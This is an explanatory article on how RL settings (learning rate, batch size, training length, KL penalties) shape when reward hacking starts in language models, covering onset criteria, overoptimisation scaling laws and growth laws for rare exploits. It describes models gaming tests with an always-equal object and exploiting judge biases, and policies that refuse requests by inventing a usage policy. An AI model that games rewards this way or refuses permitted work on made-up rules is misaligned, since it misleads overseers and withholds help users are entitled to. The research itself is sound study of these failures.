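# How learning rate, batch size and training length affect the onset of reward hacking in language models

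## What is reward hacking onset, and what can a training run vary?

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score in reinforcement learning without doing what its designers wanted. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to make highly rated kinds of response more likely. Researchers call the training score the proxy reward. It may come from software tests, an answer checker or another language model acting as a judge. What the designers want, such as a program that works, is usually harder to measure. In experiments, researchers add a more trustworthy measure of it, the gold reward, which they use only to check the proxy.

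Onset is the point in training at which reward hacking begins, and its date depends on the criterion used. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*) trained coding models against tests with known loopholes. One task was to return a list in ascending order. At step 20 of training, the model sorted the list. By step 40, it returned an object that counts as equal to anything, and the tests accepted it. But hacks did not steadily make up a quarter of the model's output until about step 164.

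### One update, step by step

Training proceeds in updates, which many papers call steps. One update runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, for instance 16 programming problems.
2. The model writes several responses to each prompt, for instance 16. Each response is a rollout, or sample. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the 16 responses differ.
3. The scoring procedure gives every rollout a proxy reward.
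4. The algorithm converts the rewards into advantages. An advantage is a number for how much better or worse a rollout did than a typical response to the same prompt.
5. The algorithm changes the weights, raising the probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowering the probability of the others.

The changed model then writes the rollouts for the next update.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which computes advantages using a value model, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. The advantage is roughly the reward minus that prediction. PPO also limits how much an update can gain from any one rollout. It takes the ratio of each piece of text's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced it. Once that ratio leaves a narrow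 band around 1 (0.8 to 1.2 in the paper's best setting), moving it further in the rewarded direction no longer improves the training objective. This limit lets PPO make several passes over the same rollouts before it samples new ones.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It does away with the value model, which is typically about as large as the model in training, and compares rollouts with one another. For a group of G rollouts from the same prompt, with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is:

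A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one of four rollouts earns a reward of 1 and the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives the update no direction. Because GRPO computes advantages by comparing rollouts within a group, GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than other methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

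### The settings of a run

The learning rate scales how far the weights move in one update. Typical values are 10⁻⁶ in *DeepSeekMath* and 3 × 10⁻⁶ in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on training a reasoning model with GRPO. Learning rates are hard to compare between projects because the same value can have a different effect when a run trains only some of the weights, and because a run may change its learning rate on a schedule.

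Batch size is the number of rollouts used in one update, which equals the number of prompts times the number of rollouts per prompt. A batch of 256 can be 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 4 prompts with 64 each. The second arrangement covers fewer tasks but gives the model more tries at each one.

Training length is the number of updates. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 256 samples per update. Their biography-writing runs lasted 200 updates and used 51,200 samples. Their coding runs lasted 400 updates and used twice as many. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a run of 10,400 updates with 512 samples per update (32 questions with 16 outputs each), or about 5.3 million samples in total.

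Many runs also include a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a paper on training with automatically checkable rewards, reports that many GRPO implementations set this penalty to zero. The recipe consists of the starting model, the prompts and their order, the learning rate, the batch size and the remaining settings.

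A researcher cannot change the batch size without changing something else. Doubling it doubles the number of samples if the number of updates stays fixed, and halves the number of updates if the number of samples stays fixed. A claim that larger batches make hacking start earlier is therefore incomplete unless it includes which quantity was held fixed.

### Three clocks

The same difficulty affects any date for onset, because one can measure training progress by the number of updates, the number of samples, or the KL distance, which is how far the model's behaviour has moved from where it started.

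KL distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model's output distribution from the starting model's. To estimate it, one samples responses from the trained model and averages the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the trained model than under the starting model. The result is in nats. If the trained model always gives a response that the starting model gave once in a thousand tries, the KL distance is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. An unchanged model has a KL distance of zero. KL distance can be used to measure how far training has progressed because it rose steadily during reinforcement learning in the experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

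Two runs can each use 51,200 samples, one in 200 updates of 256 and the other in 50 updates of 1,024. If hacking begins at update 40 in both, the first run has used 10,240 samples by then and the second has used 40,960. If hacking instead begins after 10,240 samples in both, it begins at update 40 in the first run and update 10 in the second. Onset can be predicted from whichever count, updates or samples, is the same at onset across many different recipes.

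Measuring how far a real run has progressed takes some care. PPO makes several passes over the same samples, so updates and samples have to be counted separately. Four passes over 256 rollouts, in minibatches of 64, make 16 updates from 256 samples. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 8,192 outputs at a time, and the training program split them into 16 minibatches and used each once. Updates and samples stay in proportion there, but the last minibatch trains the model on text from a version 15 updates older. The same run replaced the reference model for its KL penalty every 400 updates, so the penalty tracked the distance from a recent version of the model. Treating it as the distance from the starting model would give a figure that is far too low.

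### Criteria for onset

Any usable criterion for when reward hacking begins needs some measurement besides the reward curve. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sorts responses into correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, and the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer plus the probability of a hack. An increase in either probability raises the reward, so the curve alone doesn't show which one is growing.

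- The peak of gold reward, which Gao and colleagues located on the KL clock. Onset is the point after which the gold reward falls while the proxy reward goes on rising.
- Half of the rollouts. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define t50 as the first update at which at least half of the sampled rollouts are hacks.
- A low fixed share. One study of production training puts the line at more than 2% of episodes.
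- Hacks against correct answers. Wong and colleagues count a model as reward hacking once the responses that exploit the loophole outnumber the correct ones.
- Agreement with the truth. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, whose proxy is a language model acting as judge, treat hacking as a fall in the agreement between the judge's verdicts and an answer checker.

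Kenton and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure agreement. It is 1 when two sets of yes-or-no verdicts match completely and 0 when they match no better than chance.

The following run is invented. It has 256 samples per update, and its tests are wrong only when they accept hacks. All figures except the MCC are percentages of rollouts.

| Update | Correct (gold reward) | Hacks | Other | Accepted (proxy reward) | MCC |
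|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 28 | 0 | 72 | 28 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 35 | 1 | 64 | 36 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 40 | 4 | 56 | 44 | 0.92 |
| 80 | 43 | 10 | 47 | 53 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 40 | 24 | 36 | 64 | 0.61 |
| 120 | 34 | 38 | 28 | 72 | 0.45 |
| 140 | 25 | 54 | 21 | 79 | 0.30 |
| 160 | 14 | 72 | 14 | 86 | 0.16 |

The proxy reward climbs the whole way, with no kink to mark the change. The five criteria give five dates:

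| Criterion | Onset (update) | Samples by then |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement starts to fall | 40 | 10,240 |
| More than 2% of rollouts are hacks | 60 | 15,360 |
| Gold reward peaks | 80 | 20,480 |
| Hacks outnumber correct answers | 120 | 30,720 |
| At least half of rollouts are hacks (t50) | 140 | 35,840 |

The latest onset date is 100 updates after the earliest in a 160-update run. The order of the dates can also vary. Agreement gives the earliest date here only because the tests start out perfect, and a fallible judge's agreement could fluctuate from the beginning. The date when hacks outnumber correct answers depends on how hard the prompts are, since a model that solves one problem in ten needs few hacks to reach that point. A run whose hack rate levels off at 40% never reaches t50, and Deng and colleagues record the last training step as the onset for such runs.

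The same spread occurs in real runs. In the coding experiments of Beigi and colleagues, the share of programs passing the gold tests peaked at 49% near step 100, and the hack rate reached their 25% threshold at about step 164. The hack rate was only about 40% near step 180, so t50 came even later. Part of the gap between the peak and the threshold comes from their definition of a hack, which required a score of at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and less than 0.1 on the gold tests. Programs that passed the proxy tests but only partly satisfied the gold tests became more common before outright hacks did, which lowered the gold reward without raising the hack rate.

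The choice of threshold changes the measured onset more when a hack spreads slowly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge a known bias and recorded the reward with and without it throughout training. They define onset as the earliest step at which two smoothed signals both pass their thresholds: the gap between the two rewards, and the share of high-scoring responses that use the shortcut. They computed onset for 12 pairs of thresholds. When the judge favoured responses that praise themselves, onset always fell between steps 478 and 492. When it favoured a particular output format, onset ranged from step 301 to step 443. The model produced that format in only 66% of attempts when asked for it directly, against 95% or more for the other biases. This difficulty is probably why the format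 hack spread slowly after its discovery, so that it passed the low thresholds long before the high ones.

The choice of criterion can therefore reverse a comparison between recipes. For example, hacks might pass 2% of rollouts at update 30 under one recipe and reach 50% by update 190, while under another they pass 2% at update 60 and reach 50% by update 90. The second recipe is safer by the 2% criterion but more dangerous by t50.

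A measured hack rate can also cross a low threshold by chance. Suppose a model hacks at a steady 1% and each update draws 256 independent rollouts. Passing a 2% threshold takes at least six hacks, which happens by chance in about one update in 22. Over 20 updates, the measured rate has about a 60% chance of passing the threshold at least once. Rollouts from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, which makes the real noise larger. Beigi and colleagues guard against false alarms by requiring a hack rate of 25% at two evaluations in a row.

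## Does KL distance locate the fall in gold reward?

The peak of gold reward is the onset criterion most closely tied to KL distance, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) fitted formulas for gold reward as a function of KL. If one formula held for every training recipe, a designer could monitor KL distance during training and stop before gold reward falls, whatever the learning rate or batch size.

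### A reward model in place of people

A reward model is a language model that reads a response and outputs a score. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses. Human choices are expensive and smooth curves need many of them, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the gold reward.

They made 100,000 synthetic comparisons by taking pairs of responses to the same prompt and labelling the one with the higher gold score as better. They set aside 10% of these for testing and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. The policy, the model in training, was a GPT-3 model of 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters that had already learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting policy's average score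 was zero.

The researchers raised the proxy reward in two ways. In the reinforcement learning runs, PPO updated the policy's weights. In best-of-n sampling, the weights stayed fixed. The policy generated n responses to a prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n optimises the proxy reward more strongly.

One of the prompts asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Under a proxy of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of ten responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold reward is this erratic on single prompts, and its rise and fall becomes smooth only in the average over many prompts.

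### The two laws and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL distance, and R(d) the gold reward at that distance. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The logarithm is natural. The constants α and β come from fitting the curves separately for each method. A larger α means a faster gain, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper loss.

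Gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α/(2β)

and the gold reward there is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d* = α/β − 1, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and the gold reward there is βd*. Take α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration. Then d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and the KL distance at the peak is about 20 nats. The rest of the curve looks like this:

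| KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

The gold reward stays within 8% of its maximum between 10 and 40 nats, so a little noise in the gold scores could move the measured peak a long way along the KL axis.

The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, a KL distance of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the result well at n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the low-KL part of each curve and extrapolating to the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose its form. That formula also fails near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.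 A variant with log(1 + d) has a finite slope there, but its extrapolations were substantially worse.

Why should gold reward fall at all, instead of levelling off? Noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score c, the average gold score is then

c × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

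If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward, so gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward but never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They associate this failure with β.

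### What moved the peak and what did not

The KL distance at which gold reward peaked changed with proxy size. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 training comparisons, a single value of α fitted the reinforcement learning curves for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponential in the formula for the peak, modest changes in it shift the peak a long way. With α = 1, the peak is at 7 nats for β = 0.5, at 20 nats for β = 0.4 and at 106 nats for β = 0.3.

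Gao and colleagues also trained 12-million-parameter proxies on different numbers of comparisons, and larger datasets gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. One pass over four times as much data gave substantially better results, but four passes over the original data did no better than one.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. It also covered less KL in the same number of updates, so it must have needed more updates to reach its peak. KL distance, unlike the number of updates, therefore located the fall in this comparison, which covered only two policy sizes.

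Gao and colleagues also used their law to estimate the effect of replacing the proxy during a run. They assumed that a team trains a fresh reward model at the start of each of k equal stages, that α and β stay the same, and that the distances d add up across stages. The law then becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

and the peak moves to k times its old d, or k² times its old KL. Two stages would shift a peak from 20 nats to 80. This is a calculation, which they did not test, and they expected it to fail once the stages became short enough.

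### From KL distance to updates

In best-of-n sampling, KL distance follows from n alone. Rank all the responses the policy could give to a prompt by proxy score, and let u be a response's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a random response, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density is n·u^(n−1). The KL distance is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which works out as

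KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It grows only as fast as the logarithm of n.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further, because each update starts from where the previous one ended. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Over small distances, KL is proportional to the square of how far the policy has moved, so it grows this way if successive updates push in much the same direction and the distance moved is proportional to their number. If the updates pushed in random directions, KL would grow only in proportion to the number of updates.

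So d grows roughly linearly with the number of updates, and one can convert the KL at which gold reward peaks into an update number. Suppose a run reaches 1 nat at update 100. Then d rises by 0.01 per update, and a peak at d* = 4.5 occurs at about update 450. If doubling the learning rate doubled the speed and did nothing else, the peak would occur at about update 225, still at 20 nats. In this simplest KL account of onset, the training recipe affects only how quickly a run reaches d*, and the proxy determines the value of d*.

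The comparison with best-of-n shows that gold reward does not fall at the same KL distance under every method. Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n both to gain gold reward and to lose it, and it reached a higher peak. KL includes every change in the policy's output, even changes that affect neither reward, such as a drift towards one of two equally good phrasings. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, and they concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between different algorithms. We cannot tell from their data whether two learning rates count as different algorithms in this sense.

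### Why the KL penalty acted like early stopping

With a penalty of strength λ, training maximises the proxy reward minus λ times the KL distance. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL distance. If it grows as a·d, the objective is a·d − λd², which is largest at d = a/(2λ). The policy settles there because the penalty grows faster than the proxy reward beyond that distance. A stronger penalty makes it settle closer to the initial policy.

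Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalty strengths with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. A penalised run that settled at a given KL distance had about the same gold reward as an unpenalised run passing through that distance, so stopping the unpenalised run there would have given the same result. At the same KL, however, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider and the runs had learned different policies. Because of that wider gap, Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other runs.

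In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao (posting as leogao) was less sure of this result than of the others. It had not appeared with some other hyperparameter settings, although it had appeared again in other environments. Gao guessed that the proxy reward was higher because penalised runs take many more updates to reach the same KL, and something happens in the extra updates.

Later work is mixed:

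- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, adopted the same design with GRPO in place of PPO and a much larger gold model, gpt-oss-120b. With judges that score a response without reasoning first, gold reward again fell while proxy reward rose. A KL penalty did not improve the results.
- *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response. This may look like a conflict with Gao and colleagues, but early stopping would have the same effect on a run that had gone past its peak.
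- In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), stopping a run when a detector flagged hacking gave better win rates than a KL penalty. The penalty may simply have held the policy at the wrong distance.
- *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is the hardest to square with a fixed curve. Its method replaces the reference model for the penalty with the current policy at intervals. This beat both a constant penalty and one that shrank over time. Taking more updates between replacements also gave a better trade-off between KL and gold reward, so the same KL distance bought more gold reward when the policy took more updates to cover it.

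Many GRPO runs leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for training reasoning models, argues for this because such a model has to move far from its starting point anyway.

### The settings that stayed fixed

Gao and colleagues used the same PPO settings in every reinforcement learning run. These were mostly defaults, with a batch size of 256, a clipping parameter of 0.2 and a learning rate multiplier of 0.004. They varied the proxy, the policy size and the penalty, but not the learning rate or batch size, and they warn that other settings might show different trends. Their results therefore don't show whether the peak stays at the same KL when the learning rate changes, or whether KL predicts onset better than the number of updates or samples does.

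PPO limits the size of each update, which slows the growth of KL from the starting model. Gao and colleagues noticed that this limit seemed to produce less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why. If the size of each update affects the gold reward reached at a given KL, then the learning rate could change that reward as well as how fast KL grows.

The gold model is a limitation too. The 2023 version of the paper warns that the synthetic method gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A gold model can also fail badly. In Liu and colleagues' runs with judges that reason before scoring, the policies earned very high gold scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declaring the refusal appropriate. A search for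 a peak in gold reward would not have revealed the problem.

### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor rollouts. It trains the policy on a fixed set of response pairs, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other, with both likelihoods measured against a reference model. A coefficient in the objective controls how far the policy may move from the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used seven values of the coefficient and models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4's judgements of whether the model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

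Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The reinforcement learning law fitted them well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, had a similar error to the law, and it has the same form as the best-of-n law. The results therefore support a function of d that rises and then falls, but they don't show that it needs the logarithm in the reinforcement learning law.

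In runs with a loose limit on KL, the win rate peaked after about 25% of one pass through the data, then declined while KL kept rising. With 92,000 pairs and 128 pairs per update, that is about 180 updates. The learning rate increased gradually over the first 150 updates, so these runs had only about 30 updates at the full rate before their best measured win rate.

Policy size mattered here, unlike in Gao's experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved to much higher KL under the same constraints and began to decline almost at once, while the 6.9-billion model was less prone to overoptimisation. A likely reason is that a DPO policy also acts as its own reward model, because the objective treats the change in a response's log-probability as that response's reward. A larger policy is then also a larger proxy, and proxy size did move the peak in Gao's runs. Rafailov and colleagues used one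 learning rate and one batch size throughout.

### Choosing a KL budget from the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how α and β change with the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, approached the problem through the most that any policy could gain. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, the achievable gain in gold reward scales as

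√min(log M, K)

They model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and combine two upper bounds.

A shift of K nats can raise an average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This ceiling is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). In Gao's laws, gold reward also rises at first roughly in proportion to the square root of KL.

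The number of comparisons in the dataset, M, limits how much reward a policy can gain. M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses, and the data give no information about any others, so a policy can expect only average reward from the rest. If a share p of the responses in the dataset suit a given prompt, the policy can choose from about 2pM candidates. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ exceeds the mean by at most about σ√(2 log N), so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

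Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should scale with log(pM). A smaller budget misses some of the achievable gain, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. If p = 1, 600 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats and 300,000 support about 12.6. Using 500 times as much data therefore less than doubles the budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

The experiment tested how the gain grows with data, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better than its square root for the smallest proxy with noisy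 labels. The data clearly favour logarithmic growth, but the evidence for taking the square root of the logarithm is weaker.

There are several reasons not to apply the budget rule directly to a training run:

- Nobody knows p. The largest dataset had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. If a comparison taught the proxy nothing about other prompts, p would be 1/1,000 and the budget would be log 300, or 5.7 nats, less than half the figure for p = 1.
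- The formula describes a ceiling that stops rising. It doesn't predict where gold reward turns down.
- The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, and trained no policies. Reinforcement learning needed more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement in Gao's runs, so a budget from best-of-n could stop a PPO run too early.
- The best-of-n tests went up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. For p = 1 this is below the recommended budget for any dataset of more than about 3,000 comparisons.

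The rule also leaves out the quality of the proxy, apart from the amount of data it was trained on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge creative writing, all on labels from the same gold model. They then trained policies with an online form of DPO, in which the judge compares fresh pairs of responses from the current policy. Judges that reasoned before their verdict agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges produced policies with a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the direct judge peaked at a rating of 961, while the one trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by update 460. Neither the number of comparisons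 nor the judge's accuracy on a fixed test would have predicted that difference. Setting a KL budget for a new proxy therefore requires measuring gold reward while a policy trains against that proxy.

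## How does training make a rare exploit common?

KL distance measures change across the whole policy, but a reward hack usually starts as one rare behaviour, so its early growth adds little to the distance. If a hack grows from 0.1% to 1% of responses while all other responses keep their relative frequencies, the KL distance from the starting model is only 0.014 nats. When the hack reaches 50% of responses, the distance is 2.8 nats. Predicting onset therefore requires tracking the hack's own probability as it rises from the baseline hack rate, p0.

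A rare exploit becomes common in two stages, discovery and amplification. Discovery is the first time the exploit appears in a sampled rollout, and training cannot reinforce it before then. If each rollout contains the exploit with probability p0, discovery takes 1/p0 rollouts on average. With p0 at 0.1% and 128 rollouts per update, that is about eight updates. Amplification is the growth after discovery, and how long it takes depends on how strongly each update reinforces the exploit while it is still rare.

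### Two growth laws

The odds of a hack are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, p/(1 − p). The simplest assumption is that every update multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^c. The logarithm of the odds then rises by c per update, and the hack reaches 50%, where the odds are 1, after

T = (1/c) · ln((1 − p0)/p0)

updates. Call this the logarithmic law. The logarithm is 4.6 for p0 = 1% and 6.9 for p0 = 0.1%, so the rarer hack takes 1.5 times as long. If the odds grow by 22% per update (c = 0.2), the two hacks take 23 and 35 updates.

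Natural policy gradient follows this law when the policy is a simple softmax, which gives each possible response its own number, a logit, and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of that logit. This form of reinforcement learning corrects each update for how sensitive the policy's output is to each weight. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that each natural gradient update multiplies a response's probability by an exponential function of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

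Plain policy gradient treats rare responses differently. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give its update to the logit θ(a) of response a as

θ(a) ← θ(a) + η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where η is the learning rate, π(a) the response's current probability, r(a) its reward and r̄ the policy's average reward. The factor π(a) appears because a response contributes to the update only as often as the policy produces it.

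Suppose the policy chooses between a hack and one alternative, and the hack earns Δ more. Its advantage is (1 − p)Δ, so its logit rises by ηΔ · p(1 − p) per update, and the alternative's logit falls by the same amount. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises by k · p(1 − p), where k = 2ηΔ. If the updates are small enough to treat time as continuous, the hack reaches 50% after

T = (1/k) · [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)]

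updates. When p0 is small, the term 1/p0 dominates, so call this the inverse law. The bracket is 108 for p0 = 1% and 1,013 for p0 = 0.1%, which makes the rarer hack about nine times slower, approaching ten times as both hacks become rarer.

The two laws also predict different curves. Under the inverse law, a hack that starts at 0.1% and rises to 50% spends half of that time doubling to 0.2% and only about 1% of it climbing from 10% to 50%. Under the logarithmic law, those stages take 10% and 32% of the time. The inverse law therefore predicts a long quiet period followed by a sudden rise, even when the underlying process is smooth.

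Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared the two rules and attributed the slow response of plain policy gradient to its extra factor of π(a). The delay can be very long when several behaviours compete. Mei and colleagues studied three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy quickly converged on the best response. With the first two probabilities swapped, the second-best response became dominant first, and Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, report that the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. With the same step size, the constant-factor rule would make the best response as likely as the second-best in about 40 iterations. A common honest strategy could delay a hack with a slightly higher reward in the same way.

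### Where GRPO falls

Standard GRPO lies between the two laws. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, worked out how strongly different training methods push on a prompt when a share p of its rollouts earn the reward. If the method only subtracts the group's mean reward, the push scales with p(1 − p), as in the inverse law. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the push scale with the square root of p(1 − p). Putting that push into the same calculation gives a square-root law:

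T = (2/k) · [√((1 − p0)/p0) − √(p0/(1 − p0))]

| Law | Time for p0 = 1% | Time for p0 = 0.1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 4.6/c | 6.9/c | 1.5 |
| Square-root | 19.7/k | 63.1/k | 3.2 |
| Inverse | 108/k | 1,013/k | 9.4 |

The square-root law holds only when groups are large enough that most contain a hack. At a hack rate p of 0.1%, a group of 16 rollouts contains a hack 1.6% of the time. If the hack is the only rollout in its group that earns the reward, its advantage is √15, or 3.9, however rare the hack is. The average push then depends on how often such groups occur, which is proportional to p. A very rare hack therefore follows the inverse law at first, with a larger constant, and then the square-root law once most groups contain a hack.

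When a group is small, its rollouts often all get the same reward, so the group produces no policy gradient. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a run with four rollouts per prompt in which this happened in 69% of the recorded groups.

All three laws assume that every response has its own logit. But a language model's responses share weights, so one update changes how it responds to many prompts.

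### Planted keywords

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) directly tests these laws. Prime Intellect, which provides infrastructure for reinforcement learning, trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word, which it never told the model to use. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 updates, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

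The table gives each word's baseline frequency and the number of updates until it appeared in half of the stories. The last three columns are predictions. Each law's constant is set so that its prediction for "forgotten" matches the measured value.

| Word | Baseline | Updates to 50% | Logarithmic law | Square-root law | Inverse law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – | – |
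| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at update 100) | 29 | 88 | 431 |

Above 1%, the logarithmic law fits well, though the evidence there comes from only two words. Prime Intellect estimated that each doubling of the baseline in this range saves three to five updates. Below 1%, the hacks took much longer than the logarithmic law predicts but much less time than the inverse law predicts. The square-root law comes closest for those words, although it overestimates the time for "midnight" and underestimates it for "Tuesday".

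Prime Intellect attributed the delay at rates below 1% to an early search phase. Waiting for the first hit can explain only a little of the delay, because at a rate of 0.16% a batch of 128 contains the word about once every five or six updates, and "Tuesday" took at least 70 updates longer than the logarithmic law predicts. A better explanation is that training reinforced the word only weakly while it was still rare.

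The baselines are uncertain. All six match whole-number counts out of 640 (535, 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1), so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story. One hit in 640 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.004% to 0.9%. Even at the bottom of that interval, the logarithmic law predicts only 45 updates, so a bad baseline estimate cannot explain why the law's prediction is too low unless the growth factor also differed between words.

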